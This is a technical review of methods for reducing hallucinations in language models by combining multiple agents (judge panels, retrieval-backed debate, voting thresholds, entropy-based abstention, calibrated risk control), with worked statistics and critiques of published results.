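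If one checker is unreliable, a system might use several. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, calculate how far this can reduce errors. A model answers the same question N times, each time with probability p of being right. A judge accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. A panel of K further judges votes on each accepted answer, and its majority accepts right answers with probability A and wrong ones with probability B. The system then picks at random among the answers that pass both stages. The probability that its pick is wrong is

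(1 − p)bB / (paA + (1 − p)bB)

Suppose the model is right 33% of the time, and each judge accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. Without a judge, a random pick is wrong 67% of the time. One judge reduces this to 40%. Adding a panel of five more judges reduces it to about 7%, and using a panel of 17 instead of five reduces it to less than 1%.

The number of attempts, N, does not appear in the formula. Ten attempts leave only a 2% chance that every answer is wrong, but they also give the judges more wrong answers that they might accept. The paper has a separate formula for the chance that the system "fails", but this means only that the first judge accepts nothing, so a system whose first judge accepted every answer would never fail.

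The guarantee holds only if judges are better than chance on right and wrong answers separately, so a must be above one half and b below it. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones is informative, but a large panel of such judges would accept nearly every answer, because most of its members would approve any given wrong one. Requiring three quarters of the votes instead of half would solve the problem in this case.

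The judges must also err independently on each answer. If they all reach the same verdict on any given answer, the 25% consists of especially plausible mistakes that every judge accepts. Any answer that passes the first judge then passes the whole panel, and the system picks a wrong answer 40% of the time, whatever the panel's size. Rautenberg and Schippkus propose sending each query to the judge in a fresh context window, so that earlier verdicts cannot influence it. This makes the random draws independent but does not remove an error that the judge makes every time.

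Rautenberg and Schippkus's experiments cannot show whether real judges err independently, because they simulated the judges by flipping the correct verdict at random a quarter of the time. The results matched the formulas over 10,000 runs because the simulation made the judges' errors independent. Qwen3-4B supplied the answers, on tasks such as finding the seventh word of a sentence. The paper counts every answer other than the target word as a hallucination, even though the prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know".

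### Sharing passages

An auditor or a panel of judges can use only the question, the agents' text and what the checking model learned in training. Other systems add information that some or all of the agents lacked.

*LONGAGENT* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a system for documents too long for one model to read. The system divides a document among dozens of agents and asks them all the same question. The agent whose passage contains the answer usually gives it correctly, but many of the others invent an answer instead of reporting that their passage does not mention it, so a vote would favour the invented answers.

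When answers conflict, LongAgent takes one agent from each of two rival groups, joins their passages and asks the question again. If the combined text leads to one agent's original answer, the system drops the other group. In one example, 22 agents answered that a scholar named Sander had published an article in *The Wall Street Journal*, and one answered the *Yale Law Journal*. An agent from the majority switched to the *Yale Law Journal* after it received the lone agent's passage. The system needed two such comparisons to eliminate all 22 wrong answers because it had treated those beginning with "The" and "the" as different answers.

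This exchange raised accuracy by 18.9 points on average for texts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. The researchers had replaced key names in the documents with fictional ones so that the agents could not rely on memory. Current models can read texts of this length directly, but the procedure is still a useful example of how to resolve conflicts. It tests whether an agent keeps its answer after seeing the other side's evidence. It would not settle a conflict between two passages that state different answers, which still requires a rule about which source takes precedence.

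### New searches during a debate

In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two debaters check a claim using different sources. One retrieves three passages from an index of Wikipedia, and the other retrieves three documents from a live web search. Each decides whether its evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. After reading the other's answer, each may write a new search query and try again.

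One claim concerned the baseball player Mel Ott's career total of runs batted in (RBIs). The early searches found only single-season figures, and the agents reported that they had too little information. A new query for "total career RBIs" found the total, 1,860. Discussion without new evidence could not have supplied this number unless one of the models could already produce it.

The debate ends early if the agents agree and their answers pass two checks. At least 70% of the statements in each answer must follow from the retrieved documents (faithfulness), and each answer must score high enough on relevance to the question. If three rounds pass without such an agreement, a judge decides based on the whole debate and the average scores.

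Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking benchmarks. FEVER and FEVEROUS contain claims based on Wikipedia, while FAVIQ and AVERITEC draw on real-world questions and claims. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Model alone | Debate without retrieval | Retrieval once, before debate | Tool-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 62.0 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
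| FEVEROUS | 37.0 | 36.5 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| FAVIQ | 56.0 | 68.0 | 75.5 | 77.5 |
| AVERITEC | 33.0 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Average | 47.0 | 52.9 | 68.0 | 71.0 |

Retrieving documents once before or during debate produced the largest gain, about 15 points over debate without retrieval. Tool-MAD added another three points. Each of its scores has a margin of error of about six points because each benchmark has only 200 claims, so its lead over single retrieval is uncertain on any one benchmark. Writing new queries instead of repeating the original one added between zero and 2.5 points, or at most five claims per benchmark.

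Using two different sources mattered more. Average accuracy was about 63% when both debaters searched Wikipedia or both searched the web, eight points lower than when each searched a different one. All the debaters ran on the same model, so different evidence can make agents useful to one another even when their training is identical. The experiment does not establish that debate was necessary, because a single agent with access to both sources might have done as well, and the paper's single-agent comparison used only one.

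Tool-MAD scored 77.0% on MedQA, a set of clinical exam questions, compared with 74.0% for single retrieval. On PubMedQA, which asks about medical research findings, it scored 29.0%, compared with 21.5%. Both PubMedQA scores are below the roughly 33% expected from guessing at random between its three answers, yes, no and maybe. Something in the set-up probably went wrong for all the systems, so the 7.5-point lead is weak evidence that Tool-MAD is better.

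### A vote that "eliminates" hallucinations

In May 2026, Scientific Frontline's *AI Without Hallucinations*, a repost of a Binghamton University press release, described a protocol in which seven models consult a medical database and vote. It summed up the result as "No unmatched terms—and no hallucinations." The underlying work, Hamed and Rocha's *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification* (2026), addressed a much narrower task than the release suggests.

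ChatGPT had generated pairs of diseases and symptoms, often in everyday language. Only 40% to 64% of its symptoms appeared word for word in the Symptom Ontology, a standard vocabulary in which each term has an identification number. *From Knowledge Generation to Knowledge Verification* (2025), the study on which the protocol builds, had also found that ChatGPT invented invalid identification numbers for terms whose names were mostly right. The protocol translates each generated symptom into a standard term:

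1. A search finds the 30 terms in the vocabulary closest in meaning to the symptom.
2. Seven small open models each pick the best match from the same 30.
3. The term with the most votes wins, and the program looks up its number.

For 76.85% of 10,000 symptoms, at least four models chose the same term. For the other 23.15%, the winning term had two or three votes. The paper describes hallucination as reduced to zero because every symptom received a term from the vocabulary.

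That result follows from the design, because a model that picks from a list of real terms returns a real term even if it picks at random. The protocol prevents invented identification numbers by having models choose from a list, and one model would have been enough for that. The vote is meant to find the right match, and a count of zero unmatched terms doesn't measure whether it does.

Two matching votes are weak support for a term, because if seven models each picked one of 30 terms at random, at least two would agree 53% of the time. Four matching votes would almost never arise by chance, but they could still reflect a shared error. All seven models saw the same list, so none could choose the right term if the search had missed it. The published code breaks ties by the order in which it reads the models' files.

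Hamed and Rocha list 20 symptoms that won with fewer than four votes and describe all of them as correctly matched. Some are, such as "pulmonary hemorrhage" with "bronchopulmonary bleeding". Others are doubtful:

| Generated symptom | Chosen term |
|---|---|
| frequent pneumothorax | pleuritic chest pain |
| copper-colored skin | icteric skin |
| copper glycosylation deficit | memory impairment |
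| copper-coloredwillappearinjson | darkening of skin |

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which can cause chest pain but is not itself chest pain. Icteric skin is yellow from jaundice. The last entry is a garbled string that ChatGPT produced by mistake. The right response was to report no match, but the vote turned the string into a valid medical term with an official number, which made the hallucination harder to notice.

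A correct match also doesn't confirm the original claim. If ChatGPT wrongly listed nosebleeds as a symptom of some disease, the protocol would match "nosebleed" to the proper term and leave the false link in place. A separate step looks for the disease and the symptom in the same research abstract. Finding both is some evidence of a link, but the claim would also pass if the abstract reported that the disease does not cause nosebleeds.

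A proper test of the vote would compare the panel's choices and each model's choices with those of specialists who matched a random sample of symptoms, with "no match" as an option. Until someone runs that test, the press claim holds only for invented vocabulary terms.

### When the source is missing, misread or wrong

Agents tend to answer even when a search has missed the document they need, as it sometimes can. Zhao, Zu and colleagues trained LongAgent's members on examples whose passages did not contain the answer. As the share of such examples grew, the rate at which members correctly declined to answer rose from 51.0% to 78.6%, so they still invented an answer more than a fifth of the time. The training also lowered their accuracy from 83.3% to 78.3% when the passage did contain the answer. A checker that compares each answer with the passage could catch many of these inventions, but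 it cannot conclude that a claim is false just because three retrieved documents do not mention it.

Agents can also misread a source that does contain the answer. On MuSiQue, the three agents had passages to read, yet on 58% of the questions none of their answers matched the key. Part of this is due to strict matching, which can reject a correct answer worded differently from the key. Tool-MAD's faithfulness score is meant to catch misreadings, but it relies on a language model to check whether each statement follows from the documents. If that model misreads a passage in the same way as the debater, the mistake will pass the check.

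An answer can follow from its source and still be false if the source is false or out of date. A faithfulness score compares an answer only with the retrieved text, so it cannot detect this. Newer evidence can even lower a system's measured accuracy when the truth of a claim depends on the date. One claim in Tool-MAD's tests concerned the chief of the Fort Myers police. The web search found that the chief had recently died, which refuted the claim, but the older answer key still marked it as supported.

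Checking a second source helps only if its errors are independent of those in the first. If a web page copied a mistaken sentence from Wikipedia, a debate between a Wikipedia agent and a web agent would end in early agreement with a high faithfulness score. To avoid counting the same mistake twice, a checker would have to trace each claim to its origin, which none of these systems does.

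## Withholding an answer when agents disagree

If the agents still disagree after debate and checking, the system can abstain. Disagreement is a convenient trigger because the system can detect it without an answer key. It is also informative, since Kohli's panel made far more errors when its judges disagreed than when they were unanimous.

### Coverage and the errors that remain

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets four of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective error rate of 5%. The two figures should be reported together, since a system can reach a very low error rate by answering only trivial questions.

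A stricter vote threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the selective error rate. The table shows two panels of five agents answering questions with two possible answers, and every agent is right 72% of the time. In the first panel, the agents err independently. In the second, all five are wrong on the same 10% of questions, and on the rest each is independently right 80% of the time.

| Votes required | Independent errors: coverage | Selective error | Some shared errors: coverage | Selective error |
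|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 13.8% | 100% | 15.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 59.4% | 4.0% | 77.0% | 13.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 19.5% | 0.9% | 39.5% | 25.4% |

On the first panel, requiring unanimity removes nearly all the errors but leaves four in five questions unanswered. On the second panel, it makes the answers less reliable than a simple majority would, because it discards most of the right answers but none of the shared errors. The agents all agree on those errors, so they pass any threshold. Operators therefore need to test thresholds on questions with known answers instead of assuming that the strictest is the safest.

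Unanimity can also be rare. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz with university co-authors, five frontier models rated 1,000 user-submitted claims and disagreed on 63% of them, so a unanimity rule would have answered only 37%. Some of those disagreements may be slight, since the models could give intermediate verdicts. A looser rule may match human judgment better. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, five models checked facts in summaries of cancer research, and the panel agreed best with human experts when four models had to approve a fact.

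A system that withholds an answer can send the question to a debate between agents before sending it to a person. In *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025) have models judge retrieved articles independently, compute an agreement score, and send the claim to a debate if the score is low. Such a system should keep the original score, because debating agents tend to reach agreement whether or not they are right.

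### Thresholds for a single model

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, tested vote thresholds on repeated samples of one model. They call coverage "yield" and define "trust" as the share of given answers that are right. When Llama-3-70B answered arithmetic problems without showing its work, raising the threshold increased trust from 0.61 to 0.88 on multiplication and from 0.48 to 0.65 on expressions with several operations. The whole benefit came from withholding answers, because voting did not make the model more accurate overall.

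The smaller Llama-3-8B also extracted three findings from 500 heart-surgery reports: ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat), mitral valve stenosis (narrowing) and mitral valve regurgitation (leakage). The figures are percentages.

| Finding | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of the vote | Trust under strict voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction | 94 | 94 | 98 |
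| Mitral stenosis | 85 | 89 | 94 |
| Mitral regurgitation | 70 | 74 | 93 |

For regurgitation, errors among the given answers fell from 30% to 7%. The abstract describes the loss of yield as "relatively modest", but the paper shows yield, the share of reports that received an answer, only in plots. An upper limit can be calculated from the other figures. A stricter threshold cannot increase the number of right answers, so at most 74% of the reports received a right answer about regurgitation. If those were 93% of all answers given, the yield was at most 80%. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 69% for multiplication.

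Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues distinguish two ways a question can be hard. A bewildering question leads the model to scatter its answers, while a deceptive one leads it to a particular wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a particular wrong answer 20% of the time and assorted other answers the remaining 50%. Bewilderment is the share of assorted answers, 0.5. Deceptiveness is the particular wrong answer's share of the rest, 20/50 or 0.4. With enough samples, a plurality vote is right if deceptiveness is below one half and wrong if it is above, however bewildering the question is.

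A vote threshold works well when the model's answers are scattered. If an answer needs half the votes, a large ensemble will withhold its answer when the model gives no single answer that often. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, that answer passes even a 90% threshold. Raising the sampling temperature does little to prevent this. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues found that it changed how much the answers varied but rarely changed the ensemble's final answer.

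They prove that a stricter threshold can never raise accuracy or yield. They do not prove that it raises trust, and the panel with shared errors shows that it does not always do so.

### Entropy across agents

A vote threshold considers only the largest group of answers. Entropy takes account of all the groups. Once the system has grouped the answers by meaning, it computes each group's share p of the answers and adds up −p × ln p over the groups. For five agents:

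| Split | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 3-2 | −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 | 1.61 |

The system abstains when the entropy of the agents' answers exceeds a chosen limit. Five agents can split in only seven ways, so the limit is a coarse control. Entropy also depends on how the system groups answers. If it puts "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, a unanimous panel can look like a 3-2 split.

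The leading answer can be more likely to be right in a split with higher entropy. A 3-1-1 split has an entropy of 0.95, which is higher than that of a 3-2 split. Suppose there are five options, and each agent independently picks the right one with probability 0.6 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the leading answer is right 94% of the time after a 3-1-1 split but only 85% of the time after a 3-2 split, because two agents who agree on another answer are stronger evidence against the leading answer than two who disagree with each other. A system that abstained on the split with higher entropy would withhold the answer that is more likely to be right. The lead over the second-largest group would be a better guide in this case.

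### Teams of models

If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 40 samples, the entropy is zero and the system releases the answer. If 20 of the samples come from a second model that consistently gives the right answer, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the system can abstain.

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, compared teams of models with single models. They used 15 models with between 6 and 141 billion parameters, and 11 sets of questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. For each question, they either divided about 40 samples evenly among the members of a team or drew them all from one member. They chose the answer by plurality vote and used entropy to estimate how likely it was to be wrong.

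The table shows the percentage of teams that beat their best member on three measures. Detection is the AUROC of entropy for separating right from wrong final answers. Accuracy with abstention is the average accuracy as the system withholds more of its high-entropy answers. "Strong" teams averaged at least 70% on a separate set of exam questions. In "well-matched" teams, members' scores on that set had a standard deviation of at most five points.

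| Teams | Accuracy | Detection | Accuracy with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well matched | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Strong | 95 | 81 | 100 |
| Well matched | 90 | 68 | 98 |
| Random | 66 | 8 | 59 |

Two thirds of the random teams chose right answers more often than their best member, but almost all were worse at telling which answers to trust. Till and colleagues attribute this to weak members, which disagree with right answers and so raise the entropy of answers the system should release. They suggest that strong models' mistakes are less random, so a single strong model more often repeats the same wrong answer, and a second strong model is more useful as a check.

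The gains were small. Strong, well-matched teams improved on their best member by an average of 1.3% in accuracy, 1.8% in detection and 2.8% in accuracy with abstention. The gains over the median member, a fairer comparison for an operator without an answer key, were 3.7%, 5.6% and 5.4%. The percentages of successful teams are also weaker evidence than they appear, because all 586 strong, well-matched teams were drawn from the same 15 models. Many teams shared most of their members, so one unusually useful model could account for many of the successes.

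A weak team can still be useful to a system that answers only when agreement is nearly complete. One team of two weak models had a lower AUROC than its better member (0.663 against 0.690), but its most agreed-upon answers were more often right. This can happen because AUROC measures performance across all entropy limits, including loose ones that a cautious system wouldn't use.

All the answers were multiple-choice options or numbers, and Till and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for the absence of hallucination, so their results apply only to final answers.

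### Three checkers that must all agree

Invented references are a good case for abstention because a checker can look references up and a mistake is serious. They are also common. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined 300 references on intensive care of the brain from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, and found that 85 (28%) matched no existing publication and another 80 contained some inaccuracy.

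*MAVERICK* (Dong, Yao and Dong, 2026) describes a system in which three agents check each reference using different sources of evidence, thresholds and criteria. The system releases a verdict only if all three agree, and otherwise sends the reference to a person. In a test with 5,094 items, it reached a clear verdict on 93.4%, leaving about 336 for people. It passed none of the 1,280 fabricated references.

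According to the abstract, this result is "consistent with" a failure rate of at most 0.0024%. That figure is p³, where p is the chance that a single agent passes a fabricated reference, so p is about 2.9%. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the agents err independently on fabricated references, which the proof assumes.

The test itself shows only, with 95% confidence, that fabricated references pass at a rate no higher than about 0.23%, which is nearly 100 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. If the true rate were 0.23%, the chance of seeing none pass in 1,280 would be (1 − 0.0023)^1280, or about 5%. When none pass, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number tested, so confirming the lower rate directly would take about 125,000 fabricated references with none passing.

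If 28% of 10,000 references are fabricated, the independence figure implies that even one fabricated reference would get through in fewer than one in ten such batches, whereas the tested bound allows for six or seven in every batch.

Even a rare shared cause of failure can make agents fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose three checkers each miss 5% of fabricated references. If they err independently, all three miss the same one with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But if something causes all three to fail in 2% of cases, such as a false record that every database has copied, the system misses at least 2%, which is at least 160 times as many. Adding seven more checkers with the same weakness would not bring the rate below 2%. Each checker still misses 5% in total, so testing them one at a time cannot reveal the problem, and the operator has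 to count how often they fail together.

MAVERICK's test rules out a common cause that large, which would have let through about 26 of the 1,280. It can't rule out one that affects 0.1% of cases, because the system would still have had a 28% chance of a perfect score. Using different sources of evidence should make common causes rarer, but some may remain.

Dong, Yao and Dong also tested the design on 400 legal citations and clinical trial records and found no errors among the automated verdicts. Even if the system had decided all 400 automatically, the same calculation would still give an upper bound of about 0.75% on the error rate.

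Agreement among several agents has been presented as a way to avoid a trade-off that any single checker faces, which is that it can pass fewer fabricated references only by rejecting more real ones. Much of the benefit comes from the option to abstain. A single checker could also abstain if it had separate thresholds for passing and rejecting. It could then send the uncertain cases in between to a person and make fewer mistakes of both kinds. A fair comparison would give one good checker the same budget for human review as the group of agents.

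Requiring unanimity can make that budget large. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested reference checkers on 2,526 real and faulty entries. Without databases, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 15.4%, 16.1% and 22.8% of the real references. If those false alarms were independent, all three models would pass only 55% of real references, and nearly all the rest would go to a person. MAVERICK's higher coverage suggests that its agents raise fewer false alarms, or raise them on the same references.

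HALLMARK also shows that results depend on which faults a test includes. Its 14 types of faulty reference include invented papers, real papers with the wrong venue, and titles that are off by a word or two. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that which checker ranked first depended on whether real papers with inaccurate details were counted. MAVERICK's bound of 0.23% therefore applies only to fabrications like those in its test.

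### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A system can set its threshold from labelled examples instead of assuming independence. Kostka and Chudziak (2026) do this to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those the system accepts. Their paper, *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

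The method first lowers the confidence of any claim on which the agents disagree. Suppose five agents all give one claim a score of 0.8, while four give another claim a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 0. Both claims average 0.8. If the penalty were the standard deviation of the scores, the first claim would stay at 0.8 and the second would drop to 0.4.

A procedure called Learn-Then-Test then chooses the threshold. In general, it works like this:

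1. The designers fix the scoring rule and a risk budget, such as 2%.
2. They collect labelled claims that played no part in designing the rule.
3. For each possible threshold, they test the hypothesis that the error rate among accepted claims exceeds the budget.
4. They keep the thresholds at which the data reject that hypothesis, after allowing for the number of tests, and use the one that accepts the most claims.

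An observed error rate below the budget is not enough to show that the true rate is below it. Suppose one threshold accepts 300 of the labelled claims and two of them are false, an error rate of 0.67%. If the true rate were 2%, a result at least this good would still occur 6% of the time, so the threshold narrowly fails a test at the 5% level. With one false claim it would pass. A threshold that accepts no false claims must accept at least 149 claims to pass. The same arithmetic limits the conclusions from MAVERICK's test.

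With a 2% error limit, Kostka and Chudziak's method, which penalizes disagreement, had a recall of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler scores. If recall is the share of true claims that the system accepts, the penalty lets it accept more true claims under the same error limit.

The penalty has no effect when all the agents repeat the same false claim, since their scores do not differ. The guaranteed error limit can still hold, because the labelled claims will also contain some of these shared errors. These raise the error rate at each threshold, which reduces coverage because the procedure has to choose a stricter threshold, or none if every threshold fails.

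This protection holds only if the labels are correct and the new claims come from the same source as the labelled ones. *GridAnchor* (2026), which applies a related method to AI agents that manage energy systems, notes that the second condition can fail when the seasons change or someone replaces an agent. Updating one model in a panel is therefore a reason to recalibrate. The limit applies to the average error rate over all accepted claims. If 95% of them are on familiar topics with a 1% error rate, the other 5% could have an error rate of 21% and the overall rate would still be 2%.

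A limit on the share of false claims does not ensure that whole answers are free of them. If 2% of accepted claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026) limits the risk that an answer contains any false claim. Its system scores each claim in a combined answer by how strongly the agents' responses support it. It then finds the best-supported false claim in each labelled answer and sets a cutoff that these claims would pass in no more than a chosen share of answers. With 99 labelled answers and a tolerance of 10%, the cutoff is the tenth-highest score among these false claims, and a claim must score above it to stay in the answer.

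For biographies, the system kept only 1.7% to 9.8% of the supported claims across six tolerance levels, and 30% to 75% of the answers were empty. An empty answer meets the guarantee because it contains no false claims. At a tolerance of 10%, using agreement among the agents kept 3.1% of the supported claims, compared with 0.9% for the best score based on a single model. Agreement still kept few claims because the agents agreed so strongly on some false ones that excluding them meant discarding nearly everything else.

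On medical questions, the system kept 37.3% of the supported claims at the same tolerance. On average, 89.8% of its answers contained no unsupported claim, slightly below the 90% target. As Rahali and colleagues point out, calibration only sets the cutoff in a ranking of claims. If widely repeated false claims rank above true claims that only one agent made, no cutoff can remove the false claims without also removing the true ones.

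## Whether combined answers contain less fabricated content

Most of the experiments so far scored only a final answer (a letter, a number or a verdict). The fourth premise in the argument for agreement is that a group that gets more final answers right also writes fewer false or unsupported statements around them. Testing this premise requires scoring the text itself.

### Scoring one claim at a time

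The usual way to measure fabricated content is to split a text into single claims, check each against a reference, and report the share that fails. For example, the sentence "The patient, who has atrial fibrillation, went home on apixaban" makes one claim about a diagnosis and one about a drug. If the hospital notes list the drug but rule out the diagnosis, one of the two claims fails.

A few hundred explanations contain thousands of claims, so researchers usually have a language model check them. Jang and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B to split the texts into claims and judge each one. For exam questions, the model compared each claim with the question and with a human-written explanation of the right answer. If these didn't settle the claim, the model searched 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. A claim counted as a factual contradiction if any reference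 refuted it, and as a fabrication if no reference could support or refute it.

The fabrication count is the less reliable of the two counts, because a true claim counts as a fabrication when the search misses the passage that supports it. In a pilot, the search settled 68% of the claims that the explanation had left open. The other 32% would have counted as fabrications even if true. Fabrications also make up most of the failed claims. When GPT-5.4-mini answered the exam questions alone, 15.3% of its claims failed, and fabrications accounted for about 11 percentage points of that.

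People find this kind of judging hard too. Two annotators, both members of the research team, gave the same label to only 64% of 150 exam claims. The judge agreed with each annotator somewhat more than they agreed with each other (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.55, against 0.41). This is a good result for the judge, but the low agreement between annotators means that many claims have no obvious label. The annotators checked only the verdicts that the judge reached before searching, so no person checked the search-based verdicts.

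The judge's mistakes cancel out in comparisons between systems if they are equally common for every system, but not if groups write differently from single agents, for instance by adding correct background that is missing from the references.

The rate of false claims also depends on how it is averaged, so rates from studies that average differently are not comparable. Suppose one explanation makes two claims and another makes 18, and each contains one false claim. Pooling all the claims gives a rate of 2 in 20, or 10%. Jang and colleagues instead average the rates of the individual explanations, which here would be 50% and 5.6%, giving 28%.

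### Better scores without fewer false claims

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the very small Llama-3.2-3B. Each model worked alone and in three kinds of group, with the same model in every role:

- *Panel.* Three specialists answer separately, and a moderator combines their answers.
- *Debate.* Three agents exchange answers for two rounds, and a final agent decides.
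- *Hierarchy.* Three agents propose answers, three more write improved ones after reading all the proposals, and a final agent decides.

Every combination was tested on three clinical tasks of 200 items each. MedExpQA has exam questions, and EHRNoteQA asks about a patient's discharge notes. MIMIC-DI requires the system to find statements in a discharge summary that the record of the hospital stay does not support, and to explain its reasons. For the last two tasks, the reported rate covers claims that contradict the source or one another, but not claims that the source doesn't mention, so it could miss invented details.

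Four models, three groups and three tasks give 36 comparisons with a single agent. The group did better on the task itself in 23 of them. This is fairly weak evidence of a benefit, since 36 coin tosses would give at least 23 heads about 7% of the time. Some of the gains were also tiny. The best result on MedExpQA was 89.5%, from a DeepSeek group, which answered four more questions correctly than DeepSeek alone (87.5%).

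The hallucination rate changed clearly in 12 of the 36 comparisons, meaning that the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about two such results. Four of the 12 were decreases, all for GPT-5.4-mini, and eight were increases, spread over the other three models. In the remaining 24 comparisons, the change was too small to distinguish from noise.

Even the clear changes were mostly small. Averaged over its nine comparisons, working in a group lowered GPT-5.4-mini's rate by 1.1 percentage points. It raised DeepSeek's by 0.2, Qwen's by 1.3 and Llama's by 1.7. The choice of model mattered far more. Llama working alone had nearly twice GPT-5.4-mini's rate on the exam questions.

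Across the four models, higher task scores went with fewer hallucinations, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.97 depending on the task. Among the four set-ups of a single model, the correlation ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. Each of those figures is based on only four points, so they could vary that widely by chance. They give no reason to treat a group's higher score as a sign that its explanation is more accurate.

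### Keeping what two of three support

The panel was the most direct test of whether requiring agreement filters out false claims, because its moderator was told to discard anything that only one specialist raised. If specialists rarely made the same false claims, this rule should have removed most of them.

For GPT-5.4-mini, the panel lowered the share of fabricated claims on the exam questions from 11.0% to 9.6%. For DeepSeek, it lowered contradictions from 5.6% to 4.9% but raised fabrications from 14.7% to 17.4%. For Qwen and Llama, both kinds of error increased.

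Keeping only the claims that at least two of three specialists make reduces occasional errors but not frequent ones. Suppose a model includes a certain false claim in 20% of its answers. At least two of three independent specialists will make it about 10% of the time, so the rule halves how often it appears. If the model includes the claim 80% of the time, at least two will make it about 90% of the time, so the rule makes it more common. The panel's specialists were the same model with different instructions, so they probably tended to make many of the same false claims. The rule was also only a sentence in a prompt, and nothing prevented the moderator from adding its own claims when it wrote the new explanation.

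Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, enforce a similar rule mostly with ordinary code. Their method builds a consensus graph from several long answers:

1. It draws five answers to one prompt from a single model.
2. An alignment algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences finds the runs of words that occur in all five answers, in the same order.
3. Between these shared runs, the answers differ. A second language model groups the differing passages that mean the same thing.
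4. The system keeps every passage that appears in at least a chosen share of the answers and joins them up.
5. The second model repairs the grammar, or declines to answer if too little text is left.

In one example, three short biographies of a footballer named Felipe agree that he was born in 1977 and played in midfield, but differ on other details. The system drops those details from the merged text.

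The last step, repair, rewrites the text and so could introduce new claims. Ghosh and colleagues checked 25 biographies by hand and found that it had dropped one claim and added none. The repair step therefore controlled the content much more tightly than the panel's moderator did.

They measured factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a reference supports, in texts about 100 subjects from each of two sets. The abstract reports a gain of up to 31% over the average original answer. The introduction gives 56% for the same result, but the abstract gives 56% as the increase in abstention on unanswerable questions, so 31% is probably right. That figure is also the best case among several models and tests.

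Leaving out claims can raise a text's precision. An answer with 17 true claims and three false ones has a precision of 85%. A merged version with seven true claims and no false ones scores 100%, but the reader loses ten true facts. That may be a good trade for a drug label but perhaps not for a biography. Sampling a single model repeatedly also leaves its habitual errors in place, as in the panel.

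### More agents, or a better last one

Jang and colleagues also enlarged the groups from three agents to seven. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed on the exam questions.

| Model and group size | Panel | Debate | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, three agents | 13.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, seven agents | 13.6 | 14.8 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, three agents | 32.6 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
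| Llama-3.2-3B, seven agents | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 15.3% and Llama alone 29.7%. Five of the six rates rose slightly with more agents. On the discharge notes, four of the six rates fell, by even smaller amounts. Only one of these 12 changes was clearly different from zero.

Changing the last agent had a much larger effect. The researchers gave the saved proposals of a Llama hierarchy to GPT-5.4-mini, which wrote the final answer instead of Llama. Factual contradictions on the exam questions fell from 14.8% of claims to 4.4%. But the rate for GPT-5.4-mini alone was 4.2%, so the six earlier Llama answers made no measurable contribution. The final agent sees the original question and could have answered it without using them.

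The reverse arrangement also worked. When Llama wrote the final answer from GPT-5.4-mini's proposals, the contradiction rate was 3.1%. Jang and colleagues conclude that hallucination is high only when both the proposers and the final agent are weak.

Their own results include an exception. When DeepSeek wrote the final answer from Llama's proposals on MIMIC-DI, 23.1% of its claims contradicted the source, whereas DeepSeek alone averaged 5.0% across the two tasks with source documents. Poor proposals can evidently mislead a final agent that does well on this measure alone, at least on a task where it has to merge other agents' lists.

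### Models that can use a correction

Every group design here includes a step in which a model revises text written by copies of itself. Jang and colleagues therefore asked whether a model that revises well also benefits from working in a group. They listed the statements that the judge had flagged in each single agent's explanations, then gave the same model this list and had it answer again. The table shows the relative change in each kind of error.

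| Model | Factual contradiction | Fabrication | Contradiction of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −53% | −33% | −22% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | −31% | −16% | −27% |
| Qwen3-32B | −19% | 0% | −4% |
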